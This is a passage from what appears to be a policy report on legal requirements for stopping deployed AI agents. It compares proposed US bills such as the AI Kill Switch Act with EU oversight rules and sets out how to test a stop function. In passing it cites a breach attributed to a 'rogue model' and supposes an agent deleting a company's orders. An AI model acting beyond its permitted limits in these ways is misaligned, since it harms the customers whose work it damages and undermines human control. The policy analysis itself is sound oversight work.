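The institute's objection is weaker for stop functions than for evaluations of severe risks, because testing a stop function doesn't require predicting a rare catastrophe. A tester can start an agent on a long task, press the stop button, time how long the last process takes to end, and look for half-finished changes. Lawmakers could require providers to run these tests and report the results now, and let later standards set acceptable stopping times and safe states for each industry.

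### Proposals in the United States

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most capable AI models, and none was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The proposals vary in how clearly they address halting a model that customers already use, as opposed to blocking its release.

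- **The SAFE AI Act** would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders. Its sponsors describe a power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The regulator could also require companies to maintain specified levels of human oversight.
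- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues do not describe a separate requirement for a stop function after release. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the bill on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.
- **The FRONTIER Act** would give the government power to block dangerous models but set no binding federal safety standards, and therefore no federal standard for stopping a deployed system. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced an earlier version on July 23, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that it left decisions about releasing dangerous models to developers.

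The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Its halting power would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, seven months after Europe's first group of high-risk systems must comply.

The American proposals mainly address much larger harms than a wrongly rejected benefits application. The July text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The harm from an agent deleting one company's orders would normally fall far below those thresholds.

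A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals most directly with stopping deployed systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown if a system could cause catastrophic harm. Developers could face penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

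Under Article 14, the people overseeing a particular system must be able to stop it. The Kill Switch Act concerns a developer's control over its own system, which thousands of customers may be using. Shutting it down could needlessly interrupt nearly all of them and leave some with half-finished work. The bill's option to slow a system first would reduce that disruption. But an order from the Secretary, who would have to consult two other senior officials, would come too late to prevent harm that takes only seconds.
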